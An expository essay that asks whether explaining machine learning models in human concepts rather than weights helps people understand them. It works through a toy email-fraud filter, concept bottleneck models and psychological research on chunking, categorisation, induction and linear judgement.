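# Why people reason in concepts rather than numbers, and whether concept-level explanations help them understand machine learning models

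## Concepts, weights and what an explanation is for

A concept-level explanation explains a machine learning model's output in terms of human concepts and their influence on that output. An example is "The filter flagged this email mainly because it hurries the reader." The model itself works with numbers. It multiplies, adds and transforms them to turn an input into an answer, and a training procedure sets many of them by fitting them to examples. Since about 2017, researchers have built many methods that translate these numbers into words like "striped" or "urgent". They usually justify these methods by saying that people reason in concepts, so explanations should use concepts. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

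In psychology, a concept is a mental category, usually with a name, that a person uses to group things and infer their other properties. Someone who classes an email as "phishing" (a message that impersonates a trusted sender to steal money or passwords) expects its link to lead to a fake page. A feature is any measurable input or internal quantity that a model uses, whether or not people have a word for it. Examples are the number of exclamation marks in an email and the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. The simplest models multiply each feature by a number and add up the results; the list of multipliers is the weight vector. A neural network consists of layers of small computing units, each layer feeding the next. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Activations are also features, though most have no name.

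### An email filter

Suppose an email filter checks each message for four things: time pressure (a deadline, or the threat of one), a problem alert (news that something is wrong with an account), an attachment request, and an operational tone (the flat manner of routine business). Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The filter multiplies each by its weight and adds the results to a fixed starting value, the intercept, of −0.5. One email has a deadline, a problem alert and an operational tone, but no attachment request:

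| Concept | Weight | Present? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | +1.5 | yes | +1.5 |
| Problem alert | +1.0 | yes | +1.0 |
| Attachment request | +1.0 | no | 0 |
| Operational tone | −1.5 | yes | −1.5 |

With the intercept, the score *s* comes to 0.5. The logistic function, which squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1, turns it into a probability of fraud:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

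The filter is invented, but Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, a study of how people decide with a model's help. Their classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those alone. It used six concepts, including "time pressure", "problem alert" and "operational tone", to classify real emails, and it classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly.

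Now take another filter, which gives the same email the same score. It adds up 512 activations from the last layer of a neural network, each multiplied by its own weight:

$$s = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_{512}a_{512} = 0.5$$

The final step is as simple as before, a weighted sum followed by the logistic function, and anyone can inspect every number in it. But a person reading the email has no way to get from the message to the inputs of the sum, because they are values such as 0.83 for activation 217 rather than things she can see for herself, such as whether the email sets a deadline.

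The four-concept filter does not fully avoid unnamed numbers, because it first has to detect time pressure in the email. In the classifier that Bogani and colleagues built, a neural network turns the email into a list of unnamed numbers, and a separate small classifier for each concept then produces a yes or no from that list. A person can check these answers against the email, which is an improvement, but the four-line table does not explain how the model produces them.

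### What it takes to understand the filter

For this question, understanding a model means being able to predict its answers, say what would change them, and notice when they are wrong, rather than just feeling that one understands it.

Suppose a new email, written in a chatty voice, sets a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The filter's score is −0.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.0, which gives a 0.88 probability of fraud. A person can predict the verdict without the decimals by knowing roughly which concepts count towards fraud and which count against it.

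Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a question about change. They imagined a radiologist who works with a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays, and who wants to know whether the grade would still be severe if the model had not detected a bone spur. For the email filter, one can answer such questions by subtracting a concept's contribution from the score. If the filter flags anything above a probability of 0.5, removing either the time pressure or the problem alert would stop it from flagging the email in the table. Without the time pressure, the score falls to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27. Without the problem alert, the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. Removing the operational tone raises the probability to 0.88. One can also set activation 217 of the 512 to zero and recompute, but no one can say what edit to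 the email would have that effect, and probably no edit would change that activation alone.

Koh and colleagues caution that these answers concern a concept's value inside the model, not the concept in reality. A model can use swelling to predict arthritis because the two occur together, even though removing the swelling would not cure the knee. Similarly, deleting the deadline from a fraudulent email lowers the filter's score, but the email is still fraudulent.

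Noticing errors is harder, because the filter can go wrong in two ways. It may register time pressure in an email that says "no hurry at all", in which case the reader can see the mismatch, correct the entry and get a new verdict. The verdict can also be wrong when all four entries are correct, as it would be if the email in the table were a genuine notice from the company's IT department about a password that expires on Friday. The reader can't find this error from the explanation and has to rely on other information, perhaps the sender's address, which is not among the four concepts. Bogani and colleagues describe the hoped-for benefits of concept bottleneck models as spotting concepts that the model has wrongly detected or missed, and checking how well a prediction holds up when the concepts change. Those benefits cover the error in the "no hurry" email but not the one in the IT notice,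 where the concepts are correct.

### Where the premise came from

The papers that introduced the idea that people think in concepts to this literature mostly assumed it and cited little evidence. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that a user picks out by supplying examples of a concept, such as striped things. They describe the state of a model as a point in a vector space whose axes are things like pixels and activations, and say that "humans work in a different vector space", whose axes are an unknown set of human concepts. An explanation is then a function from the model's space to the human one. They give no reference for the claim about humans. The only work on human decision-making cited nearby, a 1989 paper by G. A. Klein on decision biases,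 supports a different point, that examples are a good way for people to interact with models. The two spaces are a neat way to state an engineering task, but they are not evidence about human thought. The method does not need such evidence, since it only asks the user for a set of examples.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), who automated the search for such concepts in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, do cite a source, "Principles of Categorization" by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, for their claim that people "typically reason in higher abstracted concepts" than single input features. Their examples of input features, a lab result and a particular hospital visit, are odd because doctors have words for both. They are contrasting the specific with the general, whereas Kim and colleagues had in mind pixels and activations, which nobody has words for. Ghorbani and colleagues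 also concede that "concept" is not easy to define precisely, so they list properties that a concept should have in an explanation of a model: its examples should mean something to people, they should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts, and the concept should matter to the model's prediction. The last property concerns the model, and a good mental category doesn't need it.

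The fullest statement is in Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It uses "concept-based thinking" to mean drawing similarities from many examples and grouping them by resemblance, and cites a 1983 article by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, "What some concepts might not be", and Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis on concept learning. A later review, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, makes the same claim more loosely, relating concepts to groupings of "similar" examples, and also cites an anthology on concepts and another piece by Rosch, both from 1999. The cited works are all older than the deep networks in question, so they can support a view of how people form categories, but they cannot show that people understand a neural network better when somebody describes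 it in those categories.

Koh and colleagues make a narrower and better supported claim. They want a model that people can question in the "concepts that practitioners reason with", and they cite no psychology of concepts. For knees, they rely on a clinical source, the 1957 paper by Kellgren and Lawrence behind the standard grading scale for osteoarthritis. They don't need a theory of the mind here, because radiologists assess bone spurs and joint narrowing directly when they assign a grade, and the profession has written these concepts down. The argument is much weaker where no such standard exists. For their other task, identifying birds, the labels came from crowdworkers who weren't bird experts, and some called a belly red while others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues settled the disagreements by majority vote within each species.

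Been Kim of Google is an author of all five of these papers, so their repetition of the premise is not independent confirmation, though the shared authorship does not count against the premise.

### Three claims in one sentence

The argument that we should explain models in concepts because people think in concepts rests partly on a psychological claim. The claim is that people sort things into categories and draw inferences from those categories more readily than they combine long lists of numbers. Laboratory studies of memory, categorisation and judgement can provide evidence for or against this claim without involving a machine learning model.

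It also contains a philosophical claim, that an explanation in terms of concepts is better, where "better" may mean something other than easier to understand. Someone might hold that "it hurries the reader" identifies what made the difference to the filter's answer, while a list of 512 products obscures it. Someone else might reply that the 512 products are what happened and the sentence about hurry is a loose summary. Data on how quickly people grasp either explanation would not settle that dispute.

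It also makes the empirical claim that people who receive concept-level explanations of actual models do better at predicting them, at saying what would change their answers, or at catching their mistakes. Only experiments with people and models can test this. The claim may be false even if people do think in concepts, because the explanation may not be true of the model. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the named concepts in these models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The claim may also be true simply because four items of any kind are easier to handle than 512.

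Later reporting of one early experiment shows how easily these claims are confused. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and made some of the captions wrong at a controlled rate. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to tell whether each network had relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people recruited online looked at saliency maps, which mark each pixel by its importance to the model, and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Kim and colleagues also computed concept scores for the same networks and reported that the scores matched the truth, but nobody in the experiment saw a concept-level explanation. Yet the 2022 review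 by Yeh and colleagues says that users in the study who received concept scores could almost always tell what the model relied on. The experiment provides evidence that saliency maps misled people and that the concept scores were accurate, but it did not test whether seeing those scores helps people understand a model, as the empirical claim requires. Nine years after that experiment, Bogani and colleagues still call the evidence for the effectiveness of concept-based explanations "very limited".

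### Concepts or numbers

An explanation can use both concepts and numbers. The four-concept filter is written in concepts and has a weight vector with four entries. The concept activation vector method also produces a number, a score between 0 and 1 for how consistently a concept pushes the model towards an answer. The 2022 review notes that one can simply treat concepts as features and compute an importance weight for each.

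The choice between concepts and numbers therefore involves two independent questions, what the units of an explanation are and how many of them there are. The bird model that Koh and colleagues built has 112 named units, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a logistic regression connects them to 200 species. That makes 22,400 weights, which is too many to hold in mind even though each is attached to something a birdwatcher could point at. By contrast, Yeh and colleagues (2019) reduced a classifier of film reviews to four directions in its activations, which kept nearly all of the classifier's accuracy (0.97 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model). Four directions are few enough to hold in mind, but the words that turn up most often near one of them are "not", "movie", "make", "too" and "film", and it is hard to say what concept that is.

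When people do better with the four-concept table than with the 512 activations, we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the names helped or the shorter list did. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary one and hold the other fixed, for instance by giving some people four named quantities and others four unnamed ones.

An explanation can also show the concepts without their weights. Bogani and colleagues showed participants six boxes, blue for each concept the model had detected and grey for each one it had not. For the email in the table, such a display would show time pressure, problem alert and operational tone in blue. A reader could check all three against the message, but she would have to guess that the operational tone counts against fraud and exactly cancels the time pressure.

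## Memory limits and what categories let people infer

People can handle only a few things in mind at once, and concepts help them in two ways. A concept lets a person hold many details in memory as a single unit, and it lets her expect properties she has not observed. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1950s, mostly without considering how to explain machines. The benefit depends on what the person already knows and on which things the category groups together.

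### Chunks

People can repeat only a few items from a list they have heard once. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, asked whether this limit is on the amount of information or the number of items. He measured information in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, and a word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. People can recall about seven digits, or 23 bits. If memory held a constant number of bits, they could recall only two or three such words.

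In an experiment that Miller describes, the psychologist Hayes read out lists at one item per second, and his listeners recalled about nine binary digits or about five words. A word carries ten times as much information as a binary digit, yet the span shrank by less than half, so the limit is mainly on the number of items. Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of smaller pieces that a person holds in memory as one unit because she already knows the pattern. Hayes's five words contained about fifteen speech sounds, but someone who knows English remembers them as five chunks.

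People can remember more by making their chunks bigger. The eighteen binary digits 101000100111001110 are too many for anyone to repeat after one look. But someone who splits them into threes (101, 000, 100, 111, 001, 110) and names each of the eight possible triplets with a digit from 0 to 7 gets 504716, which is easy to remember and to convert back into the original digits. Sidney Smith, whose work Miller reports, taught schemes like this to 20 people for five or ten minutes. Their spans for binary digits grew, but by less than he had expected. Miller thought they lost part of the next group while they were translating the last one. After long practice on himself, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits.

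Miller believed that the most common recoding in daily life is to put things into words. For example, "time pressure" can stand for an email's Friday deadline, countdown and threat to close an account. Nobody can reconstruct the email from those two words, though, the way they can recover exactly 101 from the digit 5. A concept saves memory by discarding detail, so it is a good substitute for the original only when the lost detail doesn't matter to the decision.

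In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed how much chunks depend on experience. They let players look at a chess position for five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it on another board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, a master placed around 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three players placed only a few correctly, and the master lost his advantage. He had done better on real positions because he knew patterns, such as a castled king behind its pawns, that let him remember several pieces as one chunk, not because his memory was better in general.

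The study had only three players, and its results only partly fit the theory. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the boundary between chunks. The master's chunks were larger by that measure, as they expected, but he also recalled more of them, which a fixed limit on the number of chunks does not predict. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled such experiments and reported in 1996 that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

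Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven in experiments on different abilities was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the real limit is about four chunks, and that the traditional seven includes the effects of grouping and silent repetition. He illustrated grouping with the letters "fbicbsibmirs", which are twelve items to most people but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. To measure the limit itself, an experimenter has to stop people from grouping, for example by flashing more items than they can rehearse or by making them repeat one word over and over. Cowan found that people then retain three to five items on average. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later test by Chen and Cowan, in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks,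 whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned thoroughly.

Psychologists still disagree about how many items people can hold in working memory, and about whether the limit is a number of items at all. The span varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people held about eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes. Some researchers reject the idea of fixed slots. They think people spread a limited resource over everything they are holding, and remember each item less precisely as the number of items grows. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* contrasts this view with the slot theory. Either view implies that nobody can hold 512 unfamiliar values in mind.

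Neither view implies that a written explanation should have at most four parts. Cowan excludes experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then report what they hold in memory and look back for more. A table of weights on a screen also stays visible. The memory limit applies when a reader has to remember the explanation without looking at it, for example to predict what the filter will do with tomorrow's email.

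### Relating several variables at once

People also run into a limit even when all the information they need is in front of them. Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005) by asking people to interpret interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes, two variables interact: freshness and flavour. If that difference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction has three variables, and if this pattern changes between rich and low-fat cakes, it has four. People cannot interpret such a pattern correctly by looking at one variable at a time.

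The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked. They had to complete partial descriptions to match bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that people can relate at once.

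Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 86 students a similar task about cakes after a warm-up exercise with analogies. The students solved two problems of each kind, choosing among four answers. To keep the number of words and bars about the same, Du and Sun compared one three-variable interaction with a pair of two-variable interactions, and they compared four variables with three in the same way. The percentages below pool answers across the two versions of the warm-up.

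| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two interactions of two variables | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One interaction of three variables | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two interactions of three variables | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One interaction of four variables | 72% | 65 seconds |

The amount to read was about the same within each comparison, so the drop in accuracy must come largely from having to consider more variables together. The drop was gradual, and since guessing would give about 25%, these students, who knew little about interactions beforehand, could still solve most of the four-variable problems. Du and Sun did not test five variables, the number at which Halford's academics failed.

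The limits on memory and on reasoning may have a common source. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that the two are related. In their account, people can keep only a limited number of items active in memory and can reason about only a limited number of relationships between them.

The limit found in these experiments applies to concepts that a reader must consider together, so people may still be able to follow an explanation with more than four. The email filter's score contains no interactions, since time pressure adds 1.5 whatever the tone of the message. A reader can therefore take the concepts one at a time and keep a running total, even with twenty of them, though how well people do such sums is a separate question. The limit would apply if time pressure counted only in emails that also report a problem, ask for an attachment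 and come from a stranger. The number of concepts in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty unless one also knows how many of them depend on each other.

### What a category lets a person expect

People can infer much more from a category name than from the name of a triplet of binary digits, which gives them only the three digits. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the garden expects feathers, a beak and probably flight, without having seen it.

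In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Eleanor Rosch, Carolyn Mervis and their colleagues asked people to list the attributes of objects at three levels of generality. People agreed on about three attributes for furniture, about nine for things such as chairs and lamps, and about ten for narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs and floor lamps. Going from "furniture" to "chair" therefore adds a lot of information, while going on to "kitchen chair" adds little. The researchers called the middle level basic, and found that people spontaneously name objects at this level and categorise them fastest there.

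The basic level depends on the person. Rosch and her colleagues expected maples, trout and sparrows to be basic categories, but their participants treated trees, fish and birds as basic. In 1991 James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found that experts on dogs or birds recognised narrow kinds in their own field about as quickly as basic ones. The same label can be useless detail to a novice and the natural unit for an expert, much as "rufous" was for the people who labelled the bird photographs in the study by Koh and colleagues.

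In *Inductive Judgments about Natural Categories* (1975), Lance Rips studied how people extend a new fact from one category to another. He told participants that all the animals of one species on an island had a new contagious disease, and asked how many animals of each other species would have it. Their estimates were higher for species that resembled the infected one, and also when the infected species was typical of its category. For example, they expected a disease to spread from robins to ducks more readily than from ducks to robins. Similarity alone cannot explain that difference if a robin is as similar to a duck as a duck is to a robin.

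Daniel Osherson, Edward Smith and their colleagues turned this into a formula in *Category-Based Induction* (1990). They used properties about which people knew nothing, so that only the categories could guide the judgement. In their model, a person who learns that robins have some property judges how likely it is that ostriches have it from two quantities:

$$\text{strength} = \alpha \times \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{coverage}$$

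Similarity here is how much ostriches resemble robins. Coverage is how much birds, the smallest category that includes both animals, resemble robins on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each quantity counts. With several premises, the model compares each member of the category with the premise it resembles most. A varied pair therefore covers more of the category, so the model predicts, in line with people's judgements, that a fact about hippopotamuses and hamsters supports a conclusion about all mammals better than one about hippopotamuses and rhinoceroses does.

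Reasoning through categories is easy, but it can lead to mistakes, and the model also predicts these. Suppose that α is 0.5, that robins and ostriches have a similarity of 0.2, and that robins cover the birds to a degree of 0.6. If robins have a property, the conclusion that ostriches have it too has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. For the conclusion that all birds have it, similarity and coverage are both 0.6, so the strength is 0.6. It is illogical to judge the conclusion about all birds stronger, since ostriches must have any property that all birds have, but people often do. Osherson and his colleagues called this the inclusion fallacy.

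In these studies, the members of a category also resemble each other, so the category may not matter apart from the resemblance. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman separated the two in *Categories and Induction in Young Children* (1986). They showed four-year-olds a flamingo and a bat, told them a different fact about each, and asked which fact was true of a blackbird that looked more like the bat. When told that the blackbird and the flamingo were both birds, the children chose the flamingo's fact about two thirds of the time, relying on the shared name rather than appearance.

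This readiness to follow a category is a drawback when the category is uncertain. For *Predictions from Uncertain Categorizations* (1994), Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people drawings that several children had supposedly made, then gave them a new shape and asked who had probably drawn it and what colour it would be. People admitted they were unsure which child had drawn the shape, but they usually predicted the colour from the drawings of the child they had picked and ignored the other children's.

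The email filter gives the example email a 0.62 probability of being fraudulent. Suppose that 90% of fraudulent emails and no genuine ones link to a fake page. The probability that this email links to one is then 0.62 × 0.9, or about 0.56. A reader who thinks "this is phishing" can easily infer a fake page, but will expect one with 90% confidence because the word "phishing" leaves out the doubt about whether the email is fraudulent.

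### Why the members of a category belong together

The explanations so far have relied mostly on resemblance, but Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985) that resemblance cannot explain why people have the categories they do. Any two things share endlessly many properties. A plum and a lawnmower, in their example, both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and both can be dropped. To judge two things similar, people must first decide which properties matter, and Murphy and Medin held that they do this using rough causal theories of the world. They imagined a guest at a party who jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed. People conclude that he is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, though hardly anyone has "jumps into pools in clothes" stored as a property of drunk people.

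In the same way, a deadline, an alarming message and a link to a login page belong together because a fraudster wants the victim to act before checking. Someone who understands this can recognise a fraud that uses none of the usual wording. But she may also read the fraudster's purpose into a concept-level explanation of the filter's decision, when the filter learned only that time pressure and fraud tend to occur together and its sum includes nothing about purpose.

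Psychologists have proposed three main accounts of how people decide whether something falls under a concept. Each gives a different description of how a reader would judge whether the genuine notice from the IT department about a password that expires on Friday is phishing. On the prototype account, she compares it with a summary of what phishing emails are usually like and finds a fairly good match. On the exemplar account, which Medin and Marguerite Schaffer set out in 1978, she compares it with particular emails she remembers, so one earlier notice from the same department may be enough to reassure her. On the theory account, she considers who would send such a message and why, so the sender's address matters even if she has never seen a fraudulent email from a similar one. People may well do all of these at different times. An explanation of a model that lists concepts and weights resembles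 a prototype, and it leaves out both the remembered cases and the causes.

Typicality ratings, which psychologists often cite as evidence for prototypes, are weaker evidence than they seem. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though the same people agree that a number is either odd or not. They don't define "odd number" by resemblance to 3, so a graded rating cannot show that a concept consists of resemblance to a typical member. Yeh and colleagues cite this article for the view that people think by grouping similar examples, but this finding makes it an awkward source.

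### Easy and hard groupings

Some categories are hard to learn even when every property in them is familiar. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins showed this in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961) with eight objects that differed in three ways: black or white, triangle or square, large or small. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects as a category, but only six types of category if one ignores which property plays which role. Participants learned examples of each type by guessing and getting feedback.

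Jeffrey Feldman later proposed a measure of their difficulty in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). He wrote each category as the shortest logical formula he could find, using only "and", "or" and "not", and measured the formula's length by counting every occurrence of a property. "Black" has a length of 1, and "black and triangle, or white and square" has a length of 4.

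| Type | Example of the four members | Length in Feldman (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| I | The black objects | 1 |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 |
| III | White squares and large triangles | 6 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: black, triangle, large | 6 |
| V | The black objects, but with the white large triangle in place of the black one | 6 |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of: black, triangle, large | 10 |

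Shepard and his colleagues found that people learned type I fastest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI, the hardest. Feldman's formula lengths follow the same order. He also tested 41 types of category, most of them new, and reported that difficulty rose in proportion to the length of the formula. On this account, a concept is easy to learn when a person can compress it, which connects the difficulty of concepts with Miller's point about memory.

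The match is less exact than the table suggests. Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some of Feldman's formulas are not the shortest possible. Type III can be described in four mentions, as "white and square, or large and triangle". Type II also takes four, as "black triangles and white squares", yet people found type III harder. This is likely because size plays no part in type II, so people can learn to ignore it. Kenneth Kurtz and colleagues (2013) also found that the advantage of type II over type IV was unreliable and depended on whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule.

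Suppose again that the email filter flags any email with a probability above 0.5. It then flags an email without an operational tone if the email has any of the other three concepts, and one with an operational tone only if it has time pressure together with a problem alert or an attachment request. The shortest formula for this rule mentions concepts six times: "(problem alert or attachment request) and (time pressure or no operational tone), or (time pressure and no operational tone)". Feldman gave the same length for types III, IV and V. A reader may therefore understand every concept in the filter and still find "emails that the filter flags" a hard category to grasp. The filter's four weights and its intercept express the same rule in five numbers, so in this case the numbers are about as compact as the words.

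### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum, whose 1999 doctoral thesis Yeh and colleagues also cite, studied how people learn a concept from only a few examples. In his number game, a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a simple rule. People see a few numbers that the program has picked at random from those it accepts, and judge which others it would accept. When they have seen only the number 16, they are unsure and give many numbers some chance of being accepted. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they are confident that the program accepts 4 and 32 and rejects most other numbers.

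All four examples are even, so "even numbers" fits them just as well as "powers of two". Tenenbaum explained people's preference with probabilities. If the program picks at random from a concept *h* with |*h*| members, it picks any particular member with a probability of 1/|*h*|. For *n* independent picks that all belong to the concept, the probability is

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

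There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and 6 powers of two from 2 to 64. The four examples are therefore more probable under "powers of two" by a factor of

$$\frac{(1/6)^4}{(1/50)^4} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800$$

If the program accepted all even numbers, four powers of two in a row would be a strange coincidence. After the single example 16, the factor is 50/6, or about 8, so a person who started out thinking "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two" would still slightly favour "even numbers". After all four examples, she would think "powers of two" about 480 times as likely as "even numbers", which fits the change from hesitation to confidence.

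Category size can only be part of the explanation. "Powers of two except 32" has five members, so the same formula favours it over "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2. Hardly anyone considers it, because people already have a sense of which concepts are plausible. Tenenbaum's model represents this as a prior probability for each concept. Feldman's measure partly explains where these priors come from, since a rule with an exception takes longer to state.

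The game also complicates the contrast between concepts and numbers, because its numbers fall under concepts. A person who sees 64 knows that it is even, a square and a power of two, and can infer other things from each of these. Digits can also form a chunk, as 911 does for anyone who knows the American emergency number. So "activation 217 is 0.83" is unhelpful because the reader knows nothing else about the emails that have this value, not because 0.83 is a number. A doctor who reads that a patient's temperature is 39.5 °C, by comparison, can infer a fever and a probable infection.

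### Concepts as regions in a space

Concepts may also rest on quantities that people never express as numbers. Kim and colleagues wrote, without giving a reference, that humans work in a different vector space from machines. Peter Gärdenfors had already developed a theory of this kind in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The dimensions of his spaces are qualities in which things vary, such as hue, brightness, weight and temperature. An object is a point in the space, and a property such as "red" is a region. A concept such as "apple" combines regions for colour, shape, taste and other qualities. Gärdenfors proposed that the regions for natural properties are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, so is every shade between them.

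One way to obtain such regions is to place a prototype for each category in the space and assign every other point to the nearest prototype. Suppose a reader judges emails by urgency and formality, each scored from 0 to 10. Her typical phishing email is at (8, 4) and her typical genuine notice is at (3, 7). A new email at (6, 5) has a squared distance of 2² + 1² = 5 from the phishing prototype and 3² + 2² = 13 from the genuine one, so she classifies it as phishing.

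The same comparison can be written as a weighted sum. With *p* for the phishing prototype, *q* for the genuine one and *x* for the new email, *x* is nearer to *p* exactly when

$$2(p-q)\cdot x > |p|^2 - |q|^2$$

With the numbers above, this becomes 10 × urgency − 6 × formality > 22. The new email scores 60 − 30 = 30, which is above 22, so it is classified as phishing. A person who judges that the email is "more like phishing" may therefore give the same answers as a classifier with weights of +10 and −6, without ever thinking of a weight. Comparing similarity and adding weighted features are mathematically equivalent here, at least for two prototypes and ordinary distance. This does not prove that her brain performs the calculation, because a model can fit people's judgements without describing how they reach them.

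She also may not be able to judge the underlying quantities precisely. In experiments Miller reviewed, people who had to identify a single tone by its pitch could reliably tell apart only about six. When tones varied in six ways at once, such as pitch, loudness and duration, people could distinguish about 150 kinds, although they judged each variable less accurately. These results are roughly what we would expect if people recognise things from coarse positions on many dimensions. That would explain how someone can sort emails well and still be unable to say how urgent one is on a scale from 0 to 100.

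Some concepts are not convex regions. Tenenbaum's players who saw 16, 23, 19 and 20 tended to accept other numbers around 20, and these form a convex region on the number line. The powers of two do not, because 3 lies between 2 and 4 but is not a power of two. "Black triangles and white squares" is not convex either if the dimensions are colour and shape, yet people learned it faster than most of the other categories in the experiment by Shepard and his colleagues. Other dimensions might make these concepts convex, but if any dimension is allowed, the claim that natural concepts are convex rules out little. Concepts such as "red" or "urgent" could plausibly be based on graded quantities, while "power of two" seems to need a rule.

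## How well people use numbers and weighted sums

Judging emails by resemblance can give the same answers as a weighted sum. Psychologists have compared people's judgements with such sums since the 1950s, and the sums usually fit fairly well. So people can weigh several pieces of evidence together, at least to some extent. But someone who weighs evidence well may be unable to state her weights, and she may also struggle to apply weights she is given, which is what a reader has to do when a model's weight vector is offered as an explanation.

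### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge things they cannot observe directly. They rely on cues, which are pieces of evidence that they can observe. His lens model compares the way a person uses the cues with the way the cues actually relate to the outcome. Suppose a tutor predicts students' first-year marks from an entrance test, school grades and a reference. A researcher fits one weighted sum of these cues to the marks the students later get, and another to the tutor's predictions. The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, splits the tutor's accuracy into parts:

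$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every term is a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Term | Name | What it measures in the example |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement | Agreement between the tutor's predictions and the actual marks |
| R_e | Predictability | Agreement between the actual marks and the weighted sum fitted to them |
| R_s | Consistency | Agreement between the tutor's predictions and the weighted sum fitted to them |
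| G | Matching | Agreement between the two weighted sums |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | Agreement between what the two sums leave unexplained; above 0 if the tutor notices something useful that the sums lack |

Suppose the tutor's weights are nearly right (G = 0.95), the marks are fairly predictable and her predictions fairly consistent (R_e = R_s = 0.8), and she knows nothing useful beyond the sum (C = 0). Her accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.61. If the researcher replaces her with the weighted sum fitted to her own predictions, accuracy rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, because the sum keeps her weights but always gives the same cues the same score, which raises R_s to 1. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping.

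It also leaves out anything she knows that is not in the sum. In this example the second half of the equation is C × 0.6 × 0.6, so she would need a C above about 0.42 to do better than her own formula.

Real judges have much less of this extra knowledge on average. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and C only 0.05. Formulas fitted to the judges would have reached an achievement of 0.64. These figures come from a working paper. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ slightly.

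People did worse when they had more cues to weigh. Matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. In the tasks with more than three cues, achievement was 0.46 when the experimenter supplied the value of each cue and 0.62 when people had to assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that people who assess the cues themselves pick up information that researchers leave out of their formulas. If so, someone who sees only a list of the concepts detected in an email may judge the email less well than someone who also reads the email.

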